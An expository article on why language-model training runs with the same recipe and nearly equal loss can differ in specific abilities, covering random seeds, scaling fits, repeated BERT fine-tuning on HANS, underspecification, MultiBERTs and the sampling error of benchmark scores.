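# Variation in specific abilities across training runs with equal loss

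## Loss, random seeds and scaling fits

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To train one, developers follow a recipe. They choose an architecture, a body of text and a list of settings, and an optimizer then adjusts the network's weights step by step to improve its predictions. One complete execution of the recipe is a run. The standard measure of a run is the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text held back from training. Two runs of the same recipe usually finish with almost the same loss, but the resulting models may not have the same abilities. For example, one might add three-digit numbers correctly while the other does not.

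Training a large model is expensive, so developers usually do it once, and researchers who compare two training methods often have only one run of each. They can then mistake a chance difference between the runs for a difference between the methods.

### Pretraining loss

For a held-out text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second token after reading the first, and so on down the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Lower is better. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave probability 1 to every token that actually came next.

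Two models can have the same loss on a text even if they differ in which tokens they predict well. Suppose a text has two tokens, and one model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.1. Its errors are 0.693 and 2.303 nats, and its loss is their average, 1.498. A model that gives 0.1 to the first token and 0.5 to the second has the same loss. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so it is also the same for both models (about 4.5).

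### Seeds and checkpoints

Training involves random choices, and a number called the random seed fixes them. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, list two such choices in their runs: the initial values of the weights (weight initialization) and the order of the training examples (data order). Some researchers use one seed for both, as in *LayerRoPE* (2026), a comparison of transformer designs. Others use a separate seed for each, so they can change the initial weights without changing the data order.

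Training runs with the same seed can still end with slightly different losses. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimizers, reports repeating eight runs with the same data, settings and nominal seed, and the final losses differed from the originals by up to 0.0029. Such differences usually arise because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences grow over many thousands of steps.

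A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during a run. Test scores vary between checkpoints even within a single run, so isolating the effect of the seed requires accounting for this variation first. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints, then takes the standard deviation of those averages across runs that differ only in seed. The result is the seed standard deviation of the score.

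When Kim and colleagues trained five copies of a 300-million-parameter model with different seeds, the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. Measuring loss on a finite held-out text adds some error, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) puts at 0.001 to 0.002 in its experiments. Two models' losses therefore never agree exactly, and "equal loss" means that they agree to within the small scatter between runs. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimizer studies routinely treat gaps of about 0.01 as meaningful, but such gaps are hardly larger than that scatter.

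Studies of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, usually match models on held-out accuracy instead of loss. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. Like loss, it is an average and can hide differences between models.

### Scaling fits

A scaling fit is a curve that researchers draw through several trained models to relate size, data or computing power to loss or to a test score. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 made one form of it standard:

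L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) and most other papers call it the irreducible error. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite. The constant A sets how large this added loss is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the corresponding added loss for finite data. Researchers estimate all five constants from the losses of models they have trained.

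*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the 245 original Chinchilla data points and gets E = 1.817, A = 477.8, a = 0.347, B = 2,143.6 and b = 0.367. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.358 and the data penalty is 0.354, so the predicted loss is 2.53. Doubling the parameters on the same data would lower it by about 0.077. This is roughly nine times the 0.008 scatter between Kim and colleagues' small runs, although the comparison is rough because the models and texts differ. A clear trend with size can therefore show up even with only one run per size.

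The fitted constants are less certain than the trend. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original study's optimizer had stopped too early and that its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team probably ran fewer than 500. The irreducible error, E, is especially hard to estimate. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard form to their own runs and got E = 1.42, with a standard error of 0.25. They then raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, so that the benefit of extra data could depend on model size. E dropped to 1.03, and the typical error on 1.7-billion-parameter models held out of the fit fell from 0.0174 to 0.0056. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026)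 fitted the standard form to several independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed well near the data, while the estimates of E varied wildly.

The formula has no term for the seed, so it predicts the same loss for any two runs with the same N and D. The data behind a typical fit also reveal little about seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues used one initialization seed and one stream of data unless they noted otherwise, and Lourie and colleagues fixed every seed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends against training several seeds per size, because extra model sizes, each with its own seed, are a better use of the same computing power. That is sensible advice for someone who wants the curve, but it leaves the spread of individual runs around the curve unmeasured. The fit also leaves out abilities unless the researcher adds a second fit from loss to task score.

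### Why equal loss leaves room for different abilities

Suppose that an ability affects a share w of all tokens, and that a model with the ability has a loss on those tokens that is lower by d. The total loss then changes by

change in L = w × d

Suppose an ability affects one token in 100,000 (w = 0.00001) and improves the loss on those tokens by 2 nats (d = 2). That gain multiplies the probability of the right token by about 7.4, enough to raise it from 0.1 to 0.74, which is roughly the difference between usually failing and usually succeeding. Yet the total loss changes by only 0.00002, and the scatter of 0.008 is 400 times larger. In a validation set of four million tokens, the size Kim and colleagues used, the ability would affect about 40 tokens.

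For a 2-nat difference to shift the loss by 0.008, the ability would have to affect 0.4% of tokens, or one in 250. Basic grammar may well affect that many, but three-digit addition, the plot of a particular novel or the syntax of an obscure programming language almost certainly does not, at least in ordinary web text.

Adding up many abilities helps less than one might expect, because independent differences partly cancel. Imagine a thousand abilities of the size just described, each of which a run acquires or misses on the toss of a coin. A run with all thousand would beat a run with none by 0.02 nats, and anyone would notice that. But a real run would have about half of them, a different half each time, and the standard deviation of the total loss would be only about 0.0003. Two such runs would differ on some 500 abilities and look the same on loss. (If the abilities came and went together,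 because they depended on one shared mechanism, the cancellation would fail and the loss would give more warning.)

Models with equal loss can have different abilities, but experiments are needed to show whether training runs actually differ in this way. Some researchers expect that they mostly do not. Lourie and colleagues base their method on what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, the idea that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their loss is equal. As evidence, they plot accuracy on multiple-choice tests against loss, and models of different sizes and architectures follow common trends. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues nearly the opposite, that loss is an unreliable proxy for any one skill because natural text mixes many. His example is state-space models such as Mamba (an alternative to the transformer), which often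 reach low perplexity early in training through rapid memorization but then do badly at complex reasoning.

Neither case directly addresses how two runs that differ only in seed compare. Allen-Zhu's example changes the architecture and everything that follows from it. Lourie and colleagues found their trends in runs with fixed seeds, using broad tests such as school science questions. Individual models can also vary a fair amount around a trend. Lourie and colleagues allow for this by writing that models with the same loss have a similar distribution of capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying they have the same capabilities.

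### Average scores, single abilities and individual answers

People who say that "results vary between runs" may mean average scores, single abilities, or answers to individual questions. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

The evidence that average scores vary widely between runs is weak. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter recipe, which had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across many tasks. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions.

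Scores on individual abilities vary more. The same three 3-billion-parameter runs differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The researchers were testing whether a short phase of training on artificial symbol sequences, before the ordinary text, would help with grammar. The effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so they could have reported either harm or benefit from a single run. Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity stayed relatively stable, as did HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of a passage, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied by 2 to 4%.

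Fine-tuning can produce even wider gaps. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned in Greek every time, at nearly the same length, but the share of responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. This is more a formatting failure than a missing skill, but a user would notice it.

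Individual answers can change while every score stays the same. Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 questions right may share all 100 mistakes or none of them, and if they share none, they disagree on 200 questions. Differences in individual answers can also make two equally able runs score differently. If two runs have the same underlying accuracy of 70% but err independently, their scores on a 1,000-question test will typically differ by a percentage point or two because of sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. Sampling error alone may explain some of the smaller differences between benchmark scores.

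Ensembles provide indirect evidence that runs with similar loss err in different places. Kim and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of several separately trained models at each token and rescaled them so that the probabilities again summed to one. The combined loss can be lower than the models' average loss only if the models disagree. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and three such models together got below 3.43, a gain of at least 0.14 nats from runs whose own losses vary by about 0.008. So the runs must have assigned quite different probabilities to many tokens, though this does not establish that they would answer test questions differently. The training was also unusual in that each model went over the same 200 million tokens sixteen times, and such repetition may make runs disagree more than they would on fresh text.

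## Training one pretrained model many times

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers could repeat it a hundred times when few could repeat pretraining even twice. They fine-tune one pretrained model many times with different seeds, then test the resulting copies both on examples from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and on examples that differ systematically from it (out-of-distribution).

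### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model that Google released in 2018. They trained each copy on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Every run started from the same BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier, a small output layer that turns BERT's internal values into one of the three labels.

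The runs performed similarly on held-out MNLI pairs, with accuracy ranging from 83.6% to 84.8%, and they mostly made the same mistakes. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 72%.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the same 100 models HANS, a test that McCoy and Linzen had built earlier with Ellie Pavlick to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, the premise might be "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that relies on shared words will wrongly answer "entailment". This shortcut is the lexical overlap heuristic. HANS also tests for the subsequence heuristic, which accepts any unbroken string of words from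 the premise, and the constituent heuristic, which accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

For each heuristic, HANS has pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs on which it gives the wrong one. That makes six categories, with five sentence types in each. Answers of "contradiction" and "neutral" both count as "non-entailment", so guessing would score 50%. The 100 runs scored as follows, in percent:

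| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 1 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 98 | 100 | 99 | under 1 |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
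| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy was fairly consistent across runs in five of the six categories, although in two of those every run did badly. The exception was the lexical overlap category where the shortcut fails. Within that category, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object, such as the doctor and the lawyer, ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Sampling error on a test of 1,000 pairs would be little more than one point, so it cannot explain that spread. Category averages also hide some variation. Accuracy in the constituent category ranged only from 3% to 24%, but on its sentences that open with a clause such as "Unless the senators ran", accuracy ranged from 14% to 70%.

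No run mastered the swaps. The best was only modestly more accurate than chance, while a run at 0% was wrong every time, which requires consistently applying a mistaken rule. The runs therefore differed mainly in how heavily they relied on word overlap. The better runs must have distinguished the swaps from the overlap pairs where "entailment" is correct, at least some of the time, because no run fell below 93% on those pairs. Simply predicting "non-entailment" more often would have lowered that accuracy.

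The pattern still appears in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers. There, ordinarily fine-tuned BERT scored 84.61 ± 0.19 on MNLI and 9.53 ± 9.78 on the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails.

### Why the copies diverge

Training tends to end near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small step lowers the loss further. McCoy and colleagues think the MNLI loss probably has many minima that a model like BERT is equally likely to reach. Which one a run reaches is then essentially arbitrary and can depend on small details such as the classifier's starting weights. They propose using models with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some kinds of solution over others, or training on data that covers more kinds of sentence, so that fewer minima correspond to solutions that ignore grammar.

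This was a conjecture, and Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested it on the same 100 models. They took the weights of two runs, w_A and w_B, and built a series of blends:

w(α) = α × w_A + (1 − α) × w_B, with α running from 0 to 1

They then measured the MNLI loss of each blend. If the two runs lie in the same basin of low loss, the blends also have low loss. If the loss rises partway between them, a barrier separates the runs. Juneja and colleagues compared the five runs that did best on the hard overlap pairs and the five that did worst. Runs within each group connected well, but barriers separated the two groups.

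Sorting the models by the height of these barriers produced two clusters, and a model's cluster predicted its HANS score well. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The researchers also tracked runs during fine-tuning on a second task, which asks whether two Quora questions are duplicates. Some shortcut-using runs near the boundary between clusters moved toward the better cluster late in training, but those deep inside their cluster only moved further into it, so more training would not have helped them.

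So the minima do seem to be separate. It is less clear whether they are equally good, because Juneja and colleagues found that ordinary MNLI accuracy also differed significantly between the clusters. The whole range was only 1.2 points, so a run's MNLI score could not have revealed its strategy, though the two were weakly related. Behaviour also varied gradually between the clusters, whereas some experiments on grammar learning have produced bimodal results. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) locates most of the difference between the clusters in BERT's later layers.

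### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name. Write the expected loss of a model f on data from the training source as

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y the correct output and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models whose R is close to the lowest achievable. If those models behave alike everywhere else, no harm follows. If they do not, the pipeline picks one of them arbitrarily, and a held-out test from the same source cannot show which kind it picked. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Many solutions satisfy it, and nothing in the equations favours one of them.

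They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a model learns a shortcut that works on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its predictions on data from the training source, so any well-trained copy should learn to use them, and retraining with a new seed would not help. If the problem is underspecification, copies should instead fail in different ways.

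Retraining can therefore help tell the two apart, and the 100 BERT runs appear to include both. Every run scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences where the shortcut fails (for example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers"). Something common to all the runs, in the data or in BERT itself, must be responsible. On subject-object swaps, the training did not determine how well a run would do.

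D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, health records and language. For the language experiments, they pretrained BERT-large (340 million parameters) five times from scratch. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task. They evaluated every model on an ordinary held-out test and a set of stress tests, each designed to probe one behaviour.

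The models were about equally good at rating how similar two sentences are, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. For the stress test, the researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the answers with the actual share of women in each one. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of system, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

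The researchers also repeated the MNLI experiment. Accuracy on the ordinary test again fell in a narrow band, 83.4% to 84.4%, while scores on HANS and most of the other stress tests varied much more. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. Across the 100 models, the rank correlation between HANS and each of the other tests, which covered skills such as handling misspellings, negation and numerical reasoning, was between −0.1 and 0.2. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) High correlations, around 0.8, were mainly between two versions of the same test. The negation and word overlap tests were moderately correlated, at 0.4 to 0.5.

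A run that does well on HANS is hardly more likely than any other to cope with misspellings or numbers, so developers cannot rely on finding one seed that is good at everything and need to test each behaviour separately. Accuracy on the ordinary test was also a poor predictor of stress-test results. Its rank correlation was 0.07 with HANS and 0.43 with the spelling-error test, the highest for any stress test. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models' ordinary scores differed by only a point and much of that difference was probably noise. The correlations between stress tests are better evidence, because scores on those tests varied a lot.

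### Larger models in 2026

BERT is small by current standards, and few groups can afford to fine-tune a large model 100 times. Recent replications mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Even so, they usually include fewer than ten runs.

The closest modern counterpart to the BERT experiment is in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech model with six seeds, using 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. The best and worst of the six copies differed by 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection recorded by volunteers. The seed with the best LibriSpeech result had the worst Common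 Voice result, so anyone choosing a copy by ordinary validation would have picked the worst one for other speakers. An eight-billion-parameter version with three seeds showed the same pattern more mildly, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

Ginjala and colleagues also checked whether a small test set could have produced the variation. They measured how unequally each copy treated speakers with different accents, first on 2,333 recordings and then on 8,998. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22, so the copies really did differ. The seed mattered less with larger and more varied training data, much as McCoy and colleagues had suggested it might. With 460 hours of audio, the seed had more effect than the design choice under study, how strongly to compress the audio, in 23 of 30 comparisons. With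 960 hours, which included less clean speech, it had more effect in only 6 of 30. Going over the 460 hours three times instead of once did not reduce the spread between seeds.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Three LoRA runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. The second run fell furthest behind on logic, where it scored 35.6 against 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. It also left out the requested answer line most often, so part of the drop may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

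Another pair of runs in the same project was tested on logic questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had switched to answering "unknown". The developers interpreted this as a change in the model's default answer, not in its capability. The BERT runs also differed mostly in the model's default answer when uncertain.

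The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Even if 4.4 is right, comparing two recipes takes many runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ]²

runs. For a difference of 6.3 points, the largest effect that the developers had seen, that means about 11 runs per recipe, and for 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither, and they withdrew five conclusions that they had already written down.

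Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, seems to give steadier results in the one recent replication. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent, a model that does programming and other computer tasks by issuing commands. Across three near-identical runs from the same checkpoint, average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks held out during development.

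These runs differed in more than the seed, because the team saved the final models at different training steps and used a different learning rate for one run. Those changes could be expected to add variation, so a spread of two points is reassuring. But the averages hide larger differences on single benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. Raoof and colleagues attribute most of the variation on single benchmarks to evaluation noise. When they tested one model twice, its scores usually differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and by about 11 on a set of only 50 finance tasks. The main run's performance collapsed late in training, and they took their models from before that point, so their result doesn't show whether other seeds would collapse sooner.

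Three runs of each method are too few to show that reinforcement learning is less sensitive to chance than LoRA fine-tuning. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. The agent's scores on the held-out benchmarks had an observed standard deviation of 1.0 point, so the interval is roughly 0.5 to 6.3 points, which overlaps the interval for the Greek model. The two projects also used different models and tests.

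Three runs are enough to show that a large gap can occur. With the same data and settings, the Greek model scored 68.7 once and about 76 twice. But three runs are too few to estimate precisely how often such a gap occurs, since one bad run in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. Three good runs are also weak evidence that failures are rare, because even if one run in five fails on average, all three would succeed about half the time.

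### How far the results carry over

All the copies in the original BERT experiment shared one pretrained model. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would add more variation, and the five pretrained models of D'Amour and colleagues allow a rough check. For each test, D'Amour and colleagues report how much average scores differed between the pretrained models, compared with the differences among copies of the same model. From those ratios one can estimate that the pretraining seed accounted for about a sixth of the variance in HANS scores, and the fine-tuning seed for most of the rest. On one of the spelling tests, the pretraining seed's share was more than half. Five pretrained models are too few for precise shares, but repeating only the fine-tuning clearly misses some of the variation, and on some tests most of it.

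Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times can miss nearly all of the variation in a specific ability across training runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 tiny models on artificial statements about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities, with the cities in each question either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, depending on the pretraining seed. They also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, and found that the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except in models of middling quality.

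That is nearly the opposite of the HANS result. One reason may be that the seven models included every quality level, even though only 3 of the 278 were in the top group, and such a selection exaggerates the influence of pretraining. Still, someone who had fine-tuned just one of the poor models 14 times would have seen 14 poor results and might well have concluded that the recipe could not do better. Projects such as MultiBERTs, which repeated BERT's pretraining with many seeds, address this problem.

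BERT's size and age are a further reason for caution. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) compares fine-tuned versions of BERT with 4.4 million to 340 million parameters. The four smallest scored between 50% and 52.3% on HANS as a whole, about what a model would get by answering "entailment" every time, and their runs hardly differed. The 110-million-parameter version averaged 69% over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the largest averaged 77.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Runs cannot differ much on something that none of them can do, so the famous experiment may have used BERT at the size where its runs varied most. It is hard to tell from three runs whether the spread keeps shrinking in larger models, but the speech and Greek results suggest that it does not vanish.

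In the same comparison, the 110-million-parameter version averaged 69% on HANS with one training program and 54% with another, although its MNLI accuracy was almost the same (84% and 83.7%). Software details can apparently change an out-of-distribution score more than the seed does, so runs with different software may not count as using the same recipe.

The last limitation matters most for the question of equal loss. These experiments matched models on held-out accuracy, which records only whether the right label came out on top, so two runs with the same accuracy can have different losses. The 100 copies of BERT did start from the same pretraining loss, because they started as the same model, but fine-tuning changed their weights and McCoy and colleagues did not measure that loss again. (BERT's pretraining loss is also a slightly different quantity, since BERT learns to fill in hidden words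 and not to predict the next one.)

Pretraining loss might constrain a model more tightly than MNLI accuracy does. MNLI rarely requires a model to distinguish who visited whom, whereas in ordinary text word order often determines which words are likely to come next. A model that ignored word order would therefore have a higher loss throughout pretraining. But a rarely used ability has little effect on the loss. Fine-tuning experiments cannot settle whether pretraining loss is the tighter constraint, because they do not vary the pretraining.

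## Repeating the whole pretraining run

Few researchers have repeated the whole pretraining run, and their experiments are small. The experiments include 25 runs of a 110-million-parameter model in 2021, ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model in 2024 and three runs of a 30-billion-parameter model in 2026. They are the most direct evidence on variation at equal loss, because the runs in each experiment use the same training recipe and usually end with nearly the same pretraining loss.

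### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT from scratch 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different shuffling of the training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They then fine-tuned every model on standard language tasks. On most tasks, the original 2018 BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It did better than all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and worse than all 25 at answering questions about a passage. Those two gaps may be due partly to chance and partly to small differences in the training set-up.

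The runs differed much more in how closely they followed gender stereotypes. Sellam and colleagues tested this with Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences that each contain an occupation and a pronoun. The task is to work out whom the pronoun refers to. They froze each pretrained model and trained a small classifier on it five times. Accuracy was fairly steady across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2%. Like D'Amour and colleagues, they also correlated each model's gender leanings with the actual share of women in each job, here across 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. The classifier's seed accounted for some of this variation, but pretraining accounted for a large part.

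The test has only sixty occupations, so some of the range could come from the choice of occupations. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to separate this uncertainty from the uncertainty due to seeds. The results form a grid with a row for each pretrained model and a column for each test example. The procedure draws 25 rows at random, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others drop out. It draws the columns in the same way, then computes the score from the new grid. The spread of scores over 1,000 rounds shows how uncertain the recipe's mean score is. Redrawing only the rows isolates the uncertainty due to seeds, and redrawing only the columns isolates that due to the test.

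The choice of what to redraw can change a conclusion. The team tried to weaken the stereotypes by training on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. Continuing each of the 25 runs for 50,000 steps on such text lowered the mean correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, a clear effect. Pretraining 25 new models entirely on swapped text lowered it to 0.19. For the difference between 0.26 and 0.19, the p-value, which here is the share of rounds in which the improvement disappears, was 0.005 when the team redrew only the seeds, 0.053 when it redrew only the occupations and 0.132 when it redrew both. If the team had ignored the limited size of the test and redrawn only the seeds, it would have reported an improvement that the data do not establish.

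The Multi-Bootstrap estimates how precisely 25 runs measure a training recipe's average result. It does not give a range for the result of a single new run, and adding more runs would not narrow that range.

### Ten runs with seven billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with the architecture of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on 210 billion tokens each. Only the starting weights differed. All ten runs read the same text in the same order. The final models scored as follows on four of the tests:

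| Test | Task | Questions | Mean score (%) | Seed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 164 | 11.89 | 1.75 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 1,319 | 4.10 | 0.52 |

Most of these averages vary little between runs. A standard deviation of 0.12 points on HellaSwag is about 12 questions out of 10,042, and 1.75 points on HumanEval is about three programs out of 164. Relative to the mean score, the standard deviation is larger on HumanEval (about 15%) and GSM8K (about 13%), but these models could hardly do either task.

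The ten models scored close to chance on the usual version of MMLU, a broad exam in which a model picks one of four letters. They averaged 25.86%, and guessing gives 25%. When Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer, the average rose to 37.47%, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.12. The models had evidently learned some of the answers but not how to give them as letters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture of text abruptly learned the letter format at around 800 billion tokens. The ten runs stopped long before that point, so we can't tell from them whether the timing depends on the seed.

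Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring models by the probability they give to an answer, which changes smoothly, as well as by whether the top choice is right. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the ratio of the mean to the seed standard deviation from 46 to 382. That comparison overstates the benefit, because a model that guesses would already get about 0.25 on the smooth score, and the ten runs averaged 0.268. If the guessing score is subtracted from each mean, the ratio rises from about 17 to 26, a useful but much smaller gain. On HellaSwag, the same correction removes the smooth score's advantage.

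### How much spread a finite test produces

Sampling error makes even equally able runs score differently, and its size can be calculated. Suppose that a team could repeat a recipe endlessly and give every run the same N questions. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that answer question i correctly. In any one run the question adds 1 to the total with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Accuracy is the total divided by N, so its variance across runs is

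variance of accuracy = (1/N²) × [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ cᵢⱼ]

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different questions. The covariance cᵢⱼ is the share of runs that get both i and j right, minus pᵢ × pⱼ, the share that would get both right if the two answers were unrelated.

The sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the independent part of the variance. It comes from runs gaining one question and losing another, and would be there even if no run were better than any other. Only the covariance part can reflect a difference in ability that is shared across questions. A run that is better at science tends to get many science questions right together, which makes the covariances positive.

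ARC-Challenge has 1,165 questions and the ten runs averaged 39.7%. If every question had the same chance of a correct answer, the independent part alone would give a standard deviation of

√(0.397 × 0.603 / 1,165) = 0.0143, or about 1.4 points.

This is the usual formula for sampling error, and it gives the most variation that the independent part can produce at a given average. Questions that nearly all runs get right, or nearly all get wrong, contribute almost nothing. If every run gets the same 30% of the questions right and the same 50% wrong, and has an independent 50% chance on each of the rest, the average is 40% and the standard deviation is only 0.66 points.

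The observed 0.87 falls between those two figures. If about 35% of the questions were coin tosses and the rest were certain, the independent part would be 0.87 even without any differences in ability. The average scores are not enough to determine which split is right. The observed values for HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K are below their upper limits of 0.46, 2.53 and 0.55 points. None of the four tests therefore gives clear evidence that some of the ten runs were better than others.

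Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured the two parts separately, using image classifiers that take little enough compute to train in huge numbers. Jordan repeated one training recipe 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and a few seeds passed 95%. The independent part alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Subtracting its variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points for real differences between the networks, meaning differences that would persist on an unlimited supply of similar images.

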